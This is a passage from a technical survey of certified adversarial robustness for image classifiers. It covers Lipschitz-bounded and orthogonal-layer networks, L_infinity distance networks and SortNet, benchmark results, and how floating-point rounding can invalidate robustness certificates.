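3. Let g(x) be the distance from x to this boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Moving x by one unit changes g by at most 1, so g has a global constant of 1. Its absolute value exceeds e at every point of S.

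The earlier one-variable function fell gently for two units and then steeply to zero at 2.125. Its global constant certified a radius of 0.25, and its local constant certified 2. If the nearest point of the other class is 4.25 away, the boundary of g also lies at 2.125, but the slope of g is 1 everywhere, so the global constant certifies the full 2.125.

The theorem extends to several classes, but its guarantee is limited because g is a nearest-neighbour classifier that has memorised S. For g to match the local certificates on test images, it must be built using f's predictions for those images, and the theorem does not establish how well g would classify new ones. Leino and colleagues also acknowledge that training may not find a network like g, and that the computed bound on its Lipschitz constant may be too loose.

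Experimental results are mixed on whether local or global bounds work better for training. GloRo, which uses a global bound, certified 58.4% of CIFAR-10, while an earlier method that trained with local bounds certified 51.3%. But the method that deletes inactive units certified more images when it trained with a local bound than with a global one. GloRo's network also has room for improvement, since the slopes near its test images average less than a quarter of the layer product. Leino and colleagues estimate that replacing the product with the steepest slope found anywhere would raise certified accuracy from 58% to about 64%.

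### Layers that cannot stretch

A training loss can only encourage the layer product to be tight, so another approach builds tightness into the layers by using orthogonal weight matrices. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. The squared length of Wx is then xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx, which is the squared length of x, so the layer preserves the L_2 length of every perturbation and all singular values of W are 1.

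Orthogonal layers scale all directions equally, so stacking them avoids the misalignment between layers that makes the layer product loose. Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm also gives every layer a constant of 1, but it shrinks perturbations in directions with smaller singular values. The earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, which become 1 and 1/3 after division. Ten such layers can shrink a perturbation by a factor of 59,049. The network is 1-Lipschitz, but its margins may grow far more slowly than the bound allows.

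Gradient descent does not by itself keep a weight matrix W orthogonal. Parseval networks, an early attempt to do so, add a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and I. Brau and colleagues point out that this penalty brings the weights close to orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Most later methods train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute an orthogonal matrix from it.

The Cayley transform is one such construction. It first forms A = θ - θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = -A. The layer's weight matrix is

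W = (I - A)(I + A)^(-1).

The inverse always exists. For a skew-symmetric A, the vectors v and Av are perpendicular, so the squared length of (I + A)v is |v|² + |Av|², which is zero only if v is zero. To check that W is orthogonal, transpose it and use Aᵀ = -A:

WᵀW = (I - A)^(-1) (I + A)(I - A)(I + A)^(-1).

The two middle factors commute because their product in either order is I - A². Swapping them puts each factor next to its inverse, so the whole product is I.

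For example, let θ have rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0). Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (-0.5, 0), and W has rows (0.6, -0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). W is a rotation by about 53 degrees, and it remains orthogonal however training changes θ.

The table compares this construction with others, using the formulas that Brau and colleagues collect. The matrix D is diagonal, and its entries are the row sums of the absolute values in θᵀθ.

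| Layer | Weight matrix or output | Stretch | How it handles convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I - A)(I + A)^(-1) | exactly 1 | one matrix per frequency |
| SOC | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ... | 1, apart from the omitted terms | sums the series anew for each input |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(-1/2) | exactly 1 | one matrix per frequency |
| BRO, used in BRONet | I - 2θ(θᵀθ)^(-1)θᵀ | exactly 1 | one matrix per frequency |
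| AOL | θD^(-1/2) | at most 1 | rescales an ordinary kernel |
| SLL | x - 2θD^(-1) relu(θᵀx + b) | at most 1 | ordinary kernels with a residual connection |

For an ordinary linear layer, software can compute W once after training and store it, so predictions take no more computation than usual. For convolutions, the methods that work on separate frequencies need a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even when the network only makes predictions. AOL and SLL avoid this but do not force a layer to preserve length in every direction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) notes that, in practice, AOL and SLL layers end up nearly orthogonal after training.

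### Activations that keep the gradient's length

Orthogonal layers preserve the length of the gradient, but ReLU sets the gradient to zero at every unit that is off. If half the units are off and the gradient's entries are similar in size, each ReLU layer shortens the gradient by a factor of sqrt(2), and ten layers shorten it by a factor of 32. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot make up for this with larger weights, as an ordinary network can, so its margins stay small while the bound remains 1.

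The MaxMin activation replaces each pair (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)). On each linear piece, it either leaves the two values unchanged or swaps them, so it preserves the gradient's length. The absolute value also preserves it, because its slope is 1 or -1.

The two activations are closely related. Hu and colleagues rotate the pair (a, b) by 45 degrees to get (a - b)/sqrt(2) and (a + b)/sqrt(2), take the absolute value of the first number, and rotate back. The first output is then

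(|a - b| + a + b)/2 = max(a, b),

and the second is min(a, b). An orthogonal layer can learn the rotations, so a network can do the same things with either activation.

In the example network, using the absolute value makes the bound exact. The four ReLU units computed |x1| + |x2| with a layer product of 2 sqrt(2). With absolute values, the first matrix is the identity, which has norm 1, and the output weights (1, 1) have norm sqrt(2). The product is sqrt(2), the true Lipschitz constant, and it certifies the full distance of 1.414 at (2, 1).

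The effect is also large on real images. An appendix to *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* compares the certified accuracy of GloRo networks with each activation, using whichever of two loss functions worked better for ReLU.

| Data and L_2 radius | ReLU | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 51.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 51.0% | 58.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 15.6% | 22.4% |

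Plain stacks of norm-bounded layers with ReLU also provably lack expressive power. However, Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. SLL layers combine ReLU with a residual connection, which can provide some of the expressive power that other networks get from MaxMin.

### LipNeXt and the current results

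LipNeXt combines orthogonal layers and absolute values in networks with up to two billion parameters. It does without the free matrix θ. Its optimiser updates each orthogonal matrix directly by the rule

new W = W exp(S),

where S is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. The transpose of exp(S) is exp(-S), which is also its inverse, so exp(S) is orthogonal and so is the new W. Because the steps are small, two to four terms of the series after I are usually enough. The omitted terms leave a small error, so once per epoch the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

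The network also has no convolutions. Each block adds a learned constant for each position in the image and then works as follows:

1. Multiply the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R.
2. Move one sixteenth of the channels one pixel up, and three other sixteenths down, left and right, with wrap-around at the edges.
3. Multiply by Rᵀ and by a second orthogonal matrix, and add a constant.
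4. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

No step can increase the L_2 distance between two inputs. The shifts let neighbouring pixels interact, and without them certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution within one channel, with wrap-around, preserves the L_2 norm of every image only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or -1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The theorem as stated is slightly too broad, because on a row of three pixels the kernel (2/3, 2/3, -1/3) also preserves the norm. It holds when the image is at least 2k - 1 pixels wide and high for a k by k kernel, which covers the usual small kernels.

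The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report. The last three columns show certified robust accuracy at three L_2 radii.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| LOT | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
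| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Cayley, with generated images | 68 million | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| BRO, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
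| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt's 81.7% appears to be the highest deterministic result published for this radius. However, it leads BRONet by only 0.6 percentage points at 36/255 when the networks are similar in size, so a large part of its advantage comes from scale. Among networks trained without extra data, AOL and SLL still do best at 108/255, but their ordinary accuracy is much lower.

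Training data matters more than the choice of layer. Adding images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, raised the certified accuracy of BRO layers by 7.7 points at a radius of 36/255. When earlier researchers trained seven types of Lipschitz-bounded network with such images, all seven networks scored between 76.4% and 78.3%. Larger LipNeXt models need the extra images because, without them, increasing the model's size further raises ordinary accuracy but lowers certified accuracy. The benefit of more data is limited, however. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which the training set had to double for each gain of about five percentage points.

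On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy, model for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Ordinary accuracy, model for radius 1 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported | not reported |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
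| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the small radius, BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a point of a LipNeXt model more than 20 times its size trained without them. LipNeXt has a clearer advantage at radius 1, where it certifies 8.2 points more than LiResNet. It also trains quickly for its size. Its operations run reliably in 16-bit arithmetic, and an epoch of the one-billion-parameter model takes 8.9 minutes on eight processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

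How much extra parameters help depends on whether they make the network wider or deeper. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

### What small constants cost in accuracy

Dividing all the logits of any network by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions and the same certified radii. The small constant therefore does not by itself make 1-Lipschitz networks inaccurate, contrary to a common objection.

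The Lipschitz constant matters because the training loss depends on the absolute size of the margins. Suppose two images from different classes are an L_2 distance of 2 apart. A two-class, 1-Lipschitz network can classify both correctly with the largest possible certified radius, 1, but its margins are only 1.41. Softmax turns this into a confidence of 80%, so the loss is still considerable and training continues to favor larger margins. With a constant of 32, the margins could reach 45 and the loss would be almost zero.

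In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) use a loss that makes this choice explicit. It subtracts an offset from the correct logit, as Lipschitz-margin training does in effect, and divides all logits by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 1/32 has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant of 32. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with different constants and no offset.

| Allowed constant K_2 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
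|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| No limit | 93.0% | none | 0.3% |

With a constant of 1, the loss requires margins so large that both kinds of accuracy suffer. With a constant of 128, certifying the radius requires a margin of 25.6, but the loss is already close to zero at a margin of 10, so training does little to increase the margin further. This network still withstands attacks on a third of the images at a much larger radius, so its certified accuracy is low partly because the certificate is loose.

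LiST sets the constant automatically. After each epoch, it compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on held-out images, then lowers the constant if the network is overconfident and raises it if underconfident. On CIFAR-10 the constant settled at about 34.7, with an ordinary accuracy of 86.6% and a certified accuracy of 34.5%. With an offset of 3, ordinary accuracy fell to 76.9% and certified accuracy rose to 63.1%. Matching confidence to accuracy is therefore a convenient way to set the constant, but it doesn't maximise robustness.

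Choosing a better scale does not eliminate the loss of ordinary accuracy. Even with a constant of 128 and almost no certified robustness, ordinary accuracy was 4.4 points below that of the unconstrained network, although the architectures also differed. The two LipNeXt models with two billion parameters allow a more direct comparison because they have the same architecture and the same bound on their layers. Training for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowered ordinary accuracy on ImageNet from 57.0% to 41.0%.

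## ReLU networks under L_infinity and the networks built to replace them

Orthogonal layers work well in L_2 because there are so many to choose from, but L_infinity has almost no equivalent layers. A weight matrix has an L_infinity Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the absolute weights in every row add up to at most 1. Suppose a square matrix meets this limit and preserves the L_infinity size of every perturbation. Changing one input by 1 must then change some output by 1, so that output's row has a weight of 1 or -1 for this input and zeros elsewhere. Each input needs its own row, so the matrix can only reorder its inputs and flip their signs.

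Every other square matrix within the limit shrinks some perturbations, often drastically. In the earlier 1,024 by 1,024 orthogonal matrix with entries of 1/32 or -1/32, the absolute values in each row sum to 32. We have to divide the matrix by 32 to meet the L_infinity limit, and a change of 1 in a single input then moves each output by only 1/1,024. Because the limit caps the sum of a unit's absolute weights at 1, a unit can respond fully to one input only if it ignores all the others.

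### The absolute value

One coordinate of the example network computes |x1|, whose true L_infinity Lipschitz constant is 1. As mentioned earlier, no ReLU network can compute |x1| with an L_infinity layer product below 2. To bring the product down to 1, we would have to halve the output, which would also halve every margin.

The proof by Huster and colleagues tracks one quantity through the network. For a piecewise linear function of one variable, this quantity is the sum of the absolute changes in slope plus the absolute slopes at the far left and far right. A straight line with slope 1 has a total of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Applying ReLU never increases the total, and a linear layer multiplies the largest total by at most its largest row sum. A network with layer product k therefore has a total of at most 2k along any line whose L_infinity speed is 1. The absolute value function has a total of 2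 + 1 + 1 = 4, so a network that computes it must have k of at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and -1 and n turns has a total of 2n + 2, so a network that computes it has a layer product of at least n + 1, even though the zigzag's Lipschitz constant is still 1.

In experiments on MNIST, Huster's group found that increasing a penalty on the layer product eventually stopped enlarging the certified radii on both training and test images. This suggests that the networks could not fit the data under the constraint, rather than that they overfit.

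The problem here is the bound, not the ReLU network. The formal constant, which allows every on-off combination of the units, has the correct value, 1.

### Logical OR and the limit of 1/(2d)

Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved that changing the activation is not enough, although using |z| itself as the activation, as some L_2 networks do, fixes the problem with the absolute value. A network is norm-bounded if every weight matrix has row sums of at most 1 and every activation acts on one unit at a time with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Their theorem concerns symmetric Boolean functions, such as AND, OR, majority and parity, which take d inputs that are each 0 or 1 and whose output depends only on the number of ones. For every non-constant function of this kind, there is a dataset labelled by that function on which no norm-bounded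 network certifies an L_infinity radius above 1/(2d) at every point.

A classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can do far better on the same data. Let each class's logit be minus the L_infinity distance from the input to the nearest data point of that class. Any two different Boolean inputs are at distance 1, so at every data point the correct logit is 0 and the other is -1. The margin is therefore 1, which gives a certified radius of 1/2.

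For OR, the proof goes as follows:

1. The dataset contains the all-zero input, labelled "false", and the d inputs with a single 1, labelled "true". Pair the all-zero input with each of the others. In the i-th pair only input i changes, by 1.
2. The weighted sum entering a first-layer unit changes by |w_i| in the i-th pair. Over all d pairs these changes add up to at most 1, because of the limit on row sums. The activation cannot increase them.
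3. A unit in the next layer combines such units with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, so its own changes over the d pairs also add up to at most 1. The same holds for every later layer, including the two logits.
4. The changes in both logits over all pairs therefore add up to at most 2, and in at least one pair they add up to at most 2/d. To classify both inputs of that pair with a margin of m, the difference between the logits has to change by 2m. So m is at most 1/d, and the L_infinity certificate, which is half the margin, is at most 1/(2d).

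With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the limit is 0.0006 instead of 0.5. The limit is tight because a network that averages its inputs and applies a suitable activation reaches it.

A companion theorem concerns order statistics, such as the largest or the k-th largest of d numbers. If every number moves by at most e, the k-th largest moves by at most e, so these functions have an L_infinity constant of 1. Yet for d of at least 2 and inputs between 0 and 1, every norm-bounded network misses the k-th largest by at least

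1/2 - 1/(2d)

at some input. The same pairs give the proof for the maximum. In some pair the network's output changes by at most 1/d while the maximum changes by 1, so the two errors add up to at least 1 - 1/d. A network that always outputs 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2, so for large d the best norm-bounded network is hardly better than a constant. For two inputs the minimum error is 1/4, and the linear function 1/4 + (x1 + x2)/2 already achieves it. Depth and a cleverer activation gain nothing.

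### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems apply only to networks with a norm limit on every layer, not to ReLU networks certified by other means. For example, the earlier ReLU network computes max(x1, x2) exactly and has a true L_infinity Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of its layer norms is 2 × 3 = 6.

Even passing an interval for each unit through the network can avoid the problem. For the coordinate |x1| at x1 = 2 with a radius of 1, relu(x1) lies in [1, 3] and relu(-x1) is 0, so this method gives the exact output interval, [1, 3], while the layer product gives [0, 4]. Zhang's group likewise expects that more careful ways of bounding the constant would not be subject to their theorems, but would make certification slower.

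The results don't carry over to L_2 either, because the previous section's 45-degree rotation makes the absolute value and MaxMin interchangeable under that norm. The absolute values in each row of that rotation sum to 1.414, which exceeds the L_infinity limit.

For L_2 there is even a positive result for ReLU, the 2025 proof that Brau and colleagues cite. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers of the form

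x - τWᵀ relu(Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2 / (spectral norm of W)².

On each linear piece, the layer multiplies x by I - τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The matrix I - τWᵀDW is symmetric and its eigenvalues lie between -1 and 1, so the layer's L_2 constant is at most 1. With τ = 2 and W equal to the single row (-1, 1)/sqrt(2), the layer maps (x1, x2) to (max(x1, x2), min(x1, x2)), so one residual ReLU layer can compute MaxMin.

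Every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions. Murari and colleagues use this to show that their networks can represent every single-output piecewise linear function with an L_2 constant of 1, and can approximate every single-output function with that constant on a bounded region. The first version of the theorem doesn't limit the norm of the linear map from the input to the wider hidden layers. Earlier networks of this type limit that norm to 1, so the theorem doesn't show that they can approximate all of these functions.

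A second version does limit every part of the network and needs only d + 3 hidden units per layer. It keeps a copy of the input, computes one linear function at a time, and updates a running minimum and maximum.

These layers don't solve the L_infinity problem. If W is a single row of n equal weights with an L_2 norm of 1, and τ = 2, the layer's L_infinity constant is 3 - 4/n, or almost 3 for a wide layer.

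### Sorting as an activation

Since the missing functions are order statistics, one remedy is to build sorting into the network. GroupSort, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced in 2019, divides the hidden units into groups and sorts the values in each group. MaxMin uses groups of two, and FullSort treats the whole layer as one group. Sorting has an L_infinity Lipschitz constant of 1, so a network that combines GroupSort with linear layers of L_infinity norm at most 1 also has a constant of at most 1.

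Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, proved that three-layer FullSort networks can approximate every single-output function with an L_infinity constant of 1 on a bounded region. Two-layer networks failed in their experiments on a simple surface made of three planes, but the paper does not prove that two layers can never suffice.

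Sorting whole layers is slow and makes training difficult, so practical networks used MaxMin, which needs much more depth. Each MaxMin unit depends on two weighted sums, so the total change in step 3 of the proof can double at each MaxMin layer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an M-layer MaxMin network approximating the maximum of d numbers must have an error of at least 1/2 - 2^(M-2)/d at some input. For 784 inputs and four layers, this bound is 0.495.

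Representing every Boolean function requires even more depth, which grows in proportion to d. On Boolean data, a MaxMin network can do no more than a circuit of two-input AND and OR gates with negations. A circuit of depth M with one output has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates, and most Boolean functions of d inputs need on the order of 2^d/d gates.

Deep MaxMin networks are hard to train, and earlier work on L_infinity had used at most four layers. On MNIST, a MaxMin network had a certified robust accuracy of 79.0% at a radius of 0.1 and only 2.0% at 0.3.

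### Distance neurons

An L_infinity-distance network replaces the weighted sum altogether. Each unit stores a vector w and a number b, and computes

(L_infinity distance from x to w) + b.

By the triangle inequality, moving x by e changes its distance to w by at most e. Every unit therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, whatever its parameters, and so do every layer and the whole network. Training needs no norm limits, and the certified radius is half the margin.

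With one input and w = b = 0, the unit computes |x1|. On Boolean inputs, the unit computes the maximum, which is logical OR, when b and every entry of w are -1. Two layers of such units can represent every Boolean function and, on a bounded region, every order statistic, but the number of units may grow exponentially with d.

Two layers are also enough to certify a whole training set. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang and colleagues store one training image in each hidden unit and set each logit to the negative of the distance to the nearest training image of that class. If training images of different classes are more than 2r apart, this network certifies every training image at radius r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual test radius of 8/255. Like the nearest-neighbour construction for GloRo, this network memorises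 its training data, so the result guarantees nothing about new images.

Finding a good network by training is harder because the L_infinity distance depends only on the coordinate with the largest difference, so nearly all entries of its gradient are zero. Training therefore starts with the L_8 distance, which depends on every coordinate, then raises the exponent to 1,000 and finally to infinity.

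While the exponent is small, the network's Lipschitz constant can be far above 1, which undermined the original 2021 training method. Its loss penalised every image whose margin fell below 80/255, but only 1.62% of the training images ever reached that margin. For the rest, the loss only raised the average margin, regardless of the radius being tested.

The improved method initially trains mainly on cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. As the exponent rises, the weight on cross-entropy decays to zero, leaving a second term that enlarges margins only for images the network already classifies correctly. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 33.30% to 40.06% with the same architecture.

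### SortNet

A distance unit uses only the largest difference and ignores the rest. SortNet, from the group's 2022 paper, uses all of them. Each unit adds its own vector b to the input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest as s_1, s_2 and so on, and outputs

(1 - ρ) × (s_1 + ρ s_2 + ρ² s_3 + ...),

where ρ is a fixed number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Adding b, taking absolute values and sorting all have a constant of 1. The weights are positive and add up to at most 1, so the unit's constant is at most 1. With ρ = 0 the formula reduces to a distance unit.

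Training avoids sorting the absolute values by setting each one to zero with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest. The result is s_1 with probability 1 - ρ, s_2 with probability ρ(1 - ρ), and so on, so its average is exactly the unit's output. Each training step needs only a random mask and a maximum, much like dropout, which switches off random units. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 14 seconds, compared with 19 to 87 seconds for interval-based methods on the same type of processor.

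Certification has to use the actual order of the values, but the weights shrink so fast that the ten largest values are enough. Dropping the others cannot raise the Lipschitz constant, so the certificate stays valid for the shortened network. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 8 seconds.

### Where the results stand

The main competitors are ReLU networks trained with interval bounds. Their loss uses the worst logits that the propagated intervals allow, so training narrows those intervals. Recent versions mix in adversarial examples, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed bound, and a separate verifier checks the trained network.

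One of the newest methods is AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026). It trains a network on adversarial examples to match the class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the unperturbed images. An interval loss keeps the trained network verifiable. The verifier is α,β-CROWN, which splits difficult cases and is complete given enough time.

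The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an L_infinity radius of 8/255.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing, converted from L_2 | 52.3% | 25.2% |
| Interval training | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| L_infinity-distance network, original training | 56.8% | 33.3% |
| L_infinity-distance network, improved training | 54.3% | 40.1% |
| SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |

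The first row shows the effect of the sqrt(d) loss. This test would require an L_2 radius about four times the largest one reported for the deterministic L_2 networks in the previous section.

SortNet's lead over the distance network is too small to mean much here. Its 40.39% was the best of eight runs, and the median was 40.08%, almost the same as the distance network's 40.06%. When Zhang's group trained both kinds of network the same way, however, SortNet often scored more than five points higher.

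SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at this radius in the comparison that Melis and colleagues published in June 2026. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) excludes this setting when measuring progress among ReLU networks because Lipschitz-based methods are clearly ahead. This evidence does not establish 40.39% as the record, because the June comparison has no entry for Lipschitz networks trained with generated images, and training with such images raised the L_2 results considerably.

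In the other standard settings, ReLU networks lead.

| Data and L_infinity radius | SortNet | Interval training | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.9% | 56.0% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.4% | 35.3% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.2% | 19.8% | 28.2% |

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for TinyImageNet, the SortNet figures come from a hybrid that adds a small ordinary network, certified with interval bounds, on top of SortNet. In 2022 SortNet outperformed the interval-based methods it was compared with on all of these tests. ReLU networks have since overtaken it at every radius except the largest on CIFAR-10.

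At 8/255, a PGD attack left SortNet with 41.5% accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy of 40.4% by only about one point. SortNet's larger loss is in accuracy on unperturbed images. The adversarially trained ReLU network that served as AD-CERT's teacher at this radius classified 73.6% of those images correctly and kept 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

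## What rounding does to the guarantee

A Lipschitz certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but computers run both the network and the certifier in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists this mismatch among the field's open problems.

Float32, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. Rounding normally changes the result of a single operation by at most one part in 2^24, or about 0.00000006. The error can be a far larger share of the final answer if large numbers cancel. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2^24 + 1 - 2^24, which is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64, a format with 53 binary digits. The order of operations also matters, because float32 gives 1 if the two large numbers cancel first.

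Rounding in either the certifier or the network can invalidate a certificate. The certifier may compute a Lipschitz constant that is too small or a radius that is too large. The network may produce different logits from the real-number network that the theorem describes, and using exact arithmetic in the certifier does not remove this difference.

### Rounding in the certifier

The certified L_2 radius of a linear classifier is exact, so even a slight overestimate makes the certificate false. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside the computed radius. They succeeded in more than 50% of attempts on random linear classifiers and in up to 15% on an MNIST network with certificates from a conservative verifier. For these rates, they measured the perturbation's size in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. When they used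 a guaranteed upper bound on the size instead, the rates were lower but not zero.

Subtracting a small safety amount from every radius isn't a reliable fix. The error depends on the number of inputs and operations, and some attacks still worked after Jin's group subtracted 0.1. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up.

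Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in the published code for GloRo:

- For a network with extremely small weights, around 10^-38, the code computed Lipschitz constants of 0 and certified every input at every radius. Float32 rounds the square of such a number to 0, so a norm computed from squares disappears.
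- During power iteration, the code added 10^-9 to each vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. If the length is itself tiny, this shrinks the vector in every round. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the estimated norm was about 6% too small.
- If all logits were equal, the code certified the input at every radius, although a tie lies on the decision boundary. It was meant to leave the predicted class out of the comparison but left out every class with the same logit.

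Only the first fault comes from rounding. The other two are programming errors, which Tobler and colleagues reported to the developers. The second fault can have a large effect. On an MNIST network with deliberately rescaled weights, the code gave a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an L_2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

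Tobler's group then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier uses the layer product, with one constant for each margin. It stores every number as an exact fraction, so rounding occurs only where the code includes an explicit rounding step.

For the spectral norms it uses Gram iteration, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* and which approaches the norm from above. Exact fractions would soon grow unmanageably long, so the certifier cuts each entry to 16 decimal places after every round. If T is the shortened matrix and E the part cut off, the triangle inequality gives

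norm of (T + E) ≤ norm of T + norm of E.

The certifier adds a bound on the norm of E at each step, which keeps the final result above the true norm.

Square roots also need care, since most can't be written exactly as fractions. To bound the square root of x from above, the certifier starts with a number r that is at least as large as the root and repeatedly replaces it with the average of r and x/r. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, and the product of r and x/r is x, so the certifier can stop at any step and still have an upper bound. For x = 2, starting from r = 2, the bounds are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, with the last two rounded up.

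The proof reduces precision very little on ordinary networks. At radius 0.3, the certifier verified 95.74% of the MNIST test images as robust, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's own code on the same network. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, it verified 46.12%, which differs from GloRo's result by 0.30 percentage points. The faults in GloRo's code therefore matter mainly for unusual or manipulated networks.

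Exact fractions are slow, however. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray later removed most of this cost by running the matrix products in float64 and bounding their rounding errors. For a matrix A with p rows, the error in the computed product of its transpose with A has a Frobenius norm of at most about

p × 2^-53 × (Frobenius norm of A)²,

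plus a minute term for numbers too small for the format. The algorithm adds this error to the running bound, just as Tobler's certifier adds the truncation error. The norms for the same CIFAR-10 network now took 19.5 seconds, on a newer laptop, and agreed with the exact-fraction results to within 4 parts in 100 billion.

### Why a floating-point network has no useful Lipschitz constant

Tobler's proof still assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic. Replacing K with a somewhat larger constant would not remove this assumption, because rounding can add a difference between two outputs that does not shrink as the inputs get closer.

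The function x + 1 has slope 1, but rounding in float32 can make its output change much more than its input. Float32 numbers just above 1 are 2^-23 apart. At x = 2^-24, the sum rounds to 1. At the next float32 input, 2^-47 higher, it rounds to 1 + 2^-23, so the output changes about 17 million times as much as the input. Murray therefore says that a floating-point network is not a Lipschitz function. Strictly speaking, float32 has finitely many inputs, so there is a largest ratio of output change to input change, but it is far too large to certify anything.

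In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed one input value of an image classifier by up to a millionth. The logits fluctuated irregularly, although no ReLU switched on or off. They used such fluctuations to find false certificates from Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier.

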